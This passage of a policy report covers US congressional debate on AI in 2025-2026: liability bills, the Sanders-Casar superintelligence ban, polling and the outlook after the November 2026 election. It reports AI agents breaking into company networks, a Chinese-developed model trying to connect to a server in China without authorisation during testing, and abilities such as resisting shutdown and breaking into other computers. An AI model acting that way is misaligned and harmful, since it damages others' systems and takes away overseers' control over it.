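Ohm had also asked for strict liability, which would make developers pay for damage even if their safeguards were reasonable. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of causing $100 million of damage to other companies, and a $4 million safeguard would cut that chance to 4 per cent, preventing $6 million of damage on average. Under strict liability, a developer will buy the safeguard because it costs less than the damage it prevents. A developer that pays only if its safeguards were unreasonable may not buy it, expecting a jury to accept the ones it already has. But strict liability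 may also discourage useful products, and a senator trying to win Republican votes had reason to avoid it.

A bill that Hawley introduced in September 2025 with Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat, comes closer to Hawley's slogan. It would let people sue over defective AI systems in general, as they can over other faulty products. That could help the family of a teenager harmed by a chatbot or a company whose network an AI agent damaged. It would do less for someone denied a loan by a biased system, because that person may never learn that the software was at fault.

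Hawley also ruled out a coordinated slowdown by AI companies, which some AI executives and people worried about catastrophe have asked for. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, so they would probably need an exemption. Hawley said no to an exemption, to letting companies help write the rules and to further "colluding". Someone who thinks a race between companies is the main danger could support his bill and still think he had blocked the more important measure.

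### Ernst, Peters and Gallego on China

Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the panel were more worried about China than about liability. Joni Ernst of Iowa said the United States should keep developing AI while strengthening safeguards, and that China wouldn't pause if America did. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the country had to stay competitive. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, was the exception. She asked about fraud, harm to children and incident-reporting laws.

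Gary Peters, a Democrat who had chaired the March and November 2023 hearings on AI's risks, shared the worry. He told the same panel that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the country at a disadvantage if China imposed no limits. In 2023 he had talked about civil liberties and human agency. The agents' break-in had made the risk more concrete to him and had made the race with China harder to leave.

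Gallego challenged the premise, Liu reported, asking why China would let rogue agents run loose when it heavily restricts its internet and social media. That is a good reply to the claim that Beijing would accept any level of risk at home, but a weaker one to the fear that China would use powerful agents abroad. A government that wants control can also fail to get it. In November Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told the White House that a Chinese-developed model had tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation while the Canadian company Cohere was testing it, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026).

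Ernst's and Hawley's positions are more compatible than they seemed at the hearing. Ernst argued against a pause, which Hawley didn't propose. Liability would add to developers' costs, but so would the safeguards she said she wanted. Any pause is much harder to reconcile with her view, which is why Sanders's bill drew a different kind of opposition.

### The ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban any AI that surpasses people at most kinds of thinking or that could destroy or disempower humanity, and would pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an AP story in the Los Angeles Times, described the bill as unlikely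 to pass in a Republican Congress.

The bill draws more on academic warnings about loss of control than anything else in the table does. "Scientists have been clear", Sanders said in a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The new department would take advice from leading scientists, and its staff would supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown commands or breaking into other computers. Russell had listed breaking into other computers among the behaviours that should lead to a recall, and his demand for a working off switch is close to the bill's provision on shutdown commands. Casar added a ban on AI that builds its own successors, a concern that Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn raised in the Senate a week later.

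Sanders had mostly heard from such scientists at his own events, and no committee has held a hearing on the bill. Employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill. One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path.

The bill's definition is its weakest point. "Most domains" is vague, and the ability to disempower humanity is hard to test without building the system first. This may be part of why Marcus, who wanted a strong agency, thought the bill went too far. Supporters could answer with Bengio's argument about the burden of proof, that a company shouldn't build a system unless it can show that the system doesn't meet the definition.

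Trump told the United Nations the day before that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. He had also decided to call all AI "super intelligence" in official documents, apparently unaware that researchers use the word for something more specific. A law banning superintelligence would now have to make clear that it doesn't ban all AI.

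Other Democrats addressed present harms and catastrophic risk in separate proposals. On 7 October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan for "catastrophic" risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### What the polls show

Members of Congress could find support for several of these positions in the polls. The three below asked about the speed of AI development.

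| Pollster and date | People questioned | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | 72% wanted to slow AI down, 8% to speed it up |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 voters | About 80% wanted careful development, 20% rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | 64% thought AI was moving too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

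These numbers are not good evidence of a falling trend, because the questions differ and Fox's included a reason for the fast option. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) noted that the AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the 2023 poll, favours a cautious approach. The safest conclusion is that large majorities have wanted caution since before the agents' break-ins.

In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In 2023, about three in four people in each party thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. A Republican can believe this and still not want to slow down, especially when the president says China will take the lead.

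About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said so about protecting workers. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. That ranking favours Hawley and Sanders over Ernst. But a CBS News survey from the same month found that most people wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop AI development altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported more concern about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own.

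The questions in these polls were mainly about speed, control, jobs and China, so a senator who wanted to revive the Algorithmic Accountability Act would find little in them to persuade colleagues. That might only be because of what pollsters chose to ask. When Hoes and Gilardi's respondents were asked to rate both kinds of harm, they rated immediate harms above existential ones.

In the AP-NORC poll, two-thirds of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on it. Voters also didn't clearly favour Congress to oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 28 per cent chose the industry, 26 per cent the states and 24 per cent Congress.

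### What a Democratic Congress may change

In November Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, to at least 173 for Republicans, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. A voter angry that a nearby data centre had raised electricity bills would have given the same answer as one afraid of extinction, so the result gives Congress a reason to act but doesn't show what voters want it to do.

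The surest change is that Democrats will set the agenda of hearings, because they will chair every committee from January 2027. The new chairs will be able to call the company executives whom Casar could not summon by letter. Ed Markey, who wrote the facial recognition moratorium, joked on election night about how many subpoenas Democrats planned to issue. Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has worked on the 2024 privacy draft with its civil rights protections and on a plan for catastrophic risk. Jamie Raskin, who sat on the 2019 facial recognition panel, is the senior Democrat on House Judiciary, which Jordan now chairs.

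Hawley, the Republican who did most to bring academic warnings into legislation, will lose his subcommittee chairmanship and depend on Democrats to hold hearings on his bills. Durbin, Peters and Ernst didn't run again, so the Senate will lose one of Hawley's co-sponsors and two of the senators who worried most openly in September about falling behind China.

Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives if every Democrat agreed. Every bill in the table, including the GUARD Act, lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

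These numbers favour the bills with Republican sponsors, which are mostly about severe risks, agents and children. However many hearings Democrats hold on biased lending or police face searches, a bill on either will need support from Republicans who have come to see such rules as ideological. A limit on government surveillance of the kind Jordan and Meadows wanted in 2019 may have the best chance of passing. Republicans may be less interested in one, and Democrats more, while a Republican president runs the agencies.

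By December, lawmakers had not agreed on a text even for severe risks. AP listed federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a kill switch among the leading ideas. Lawmakers also hadn't decided whether a federal law should override state laws. That question may have become harder because Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have full control of six more state governments, so Democrats in Washington may be less willing to override laws that fellow Democrats are about to write. The companies would prefer one national rule and might accept stricter federal terms in return.

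It is also uncertain whether there will be a select committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker, hadn't ruled one out in October, but Semafor later reported that some incoming chairs were lobbying to protect their own committees' powers. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader on 1 December over Van Hollen. Van Hollen had backed a select committee, and Schumer hadn't said what he thought of one.

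Nat Purser, who works on policy for an institute that wants compulsory audits of the most advanced AI, told AP she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". She might be right, since public concern has grown since 2023 and the incidents have given both parties something specific to legislate about. But Hawley and Blumenthal published their framework three years earlier, when the industry's best-known executive was asking for licences, and it didn't produce a law. Predictions about Congress in 2027 also depend on the next incident, which could be another break-in by agents, a wrongful arrest or a child's death, and could change which witnesses the new chairs call first.
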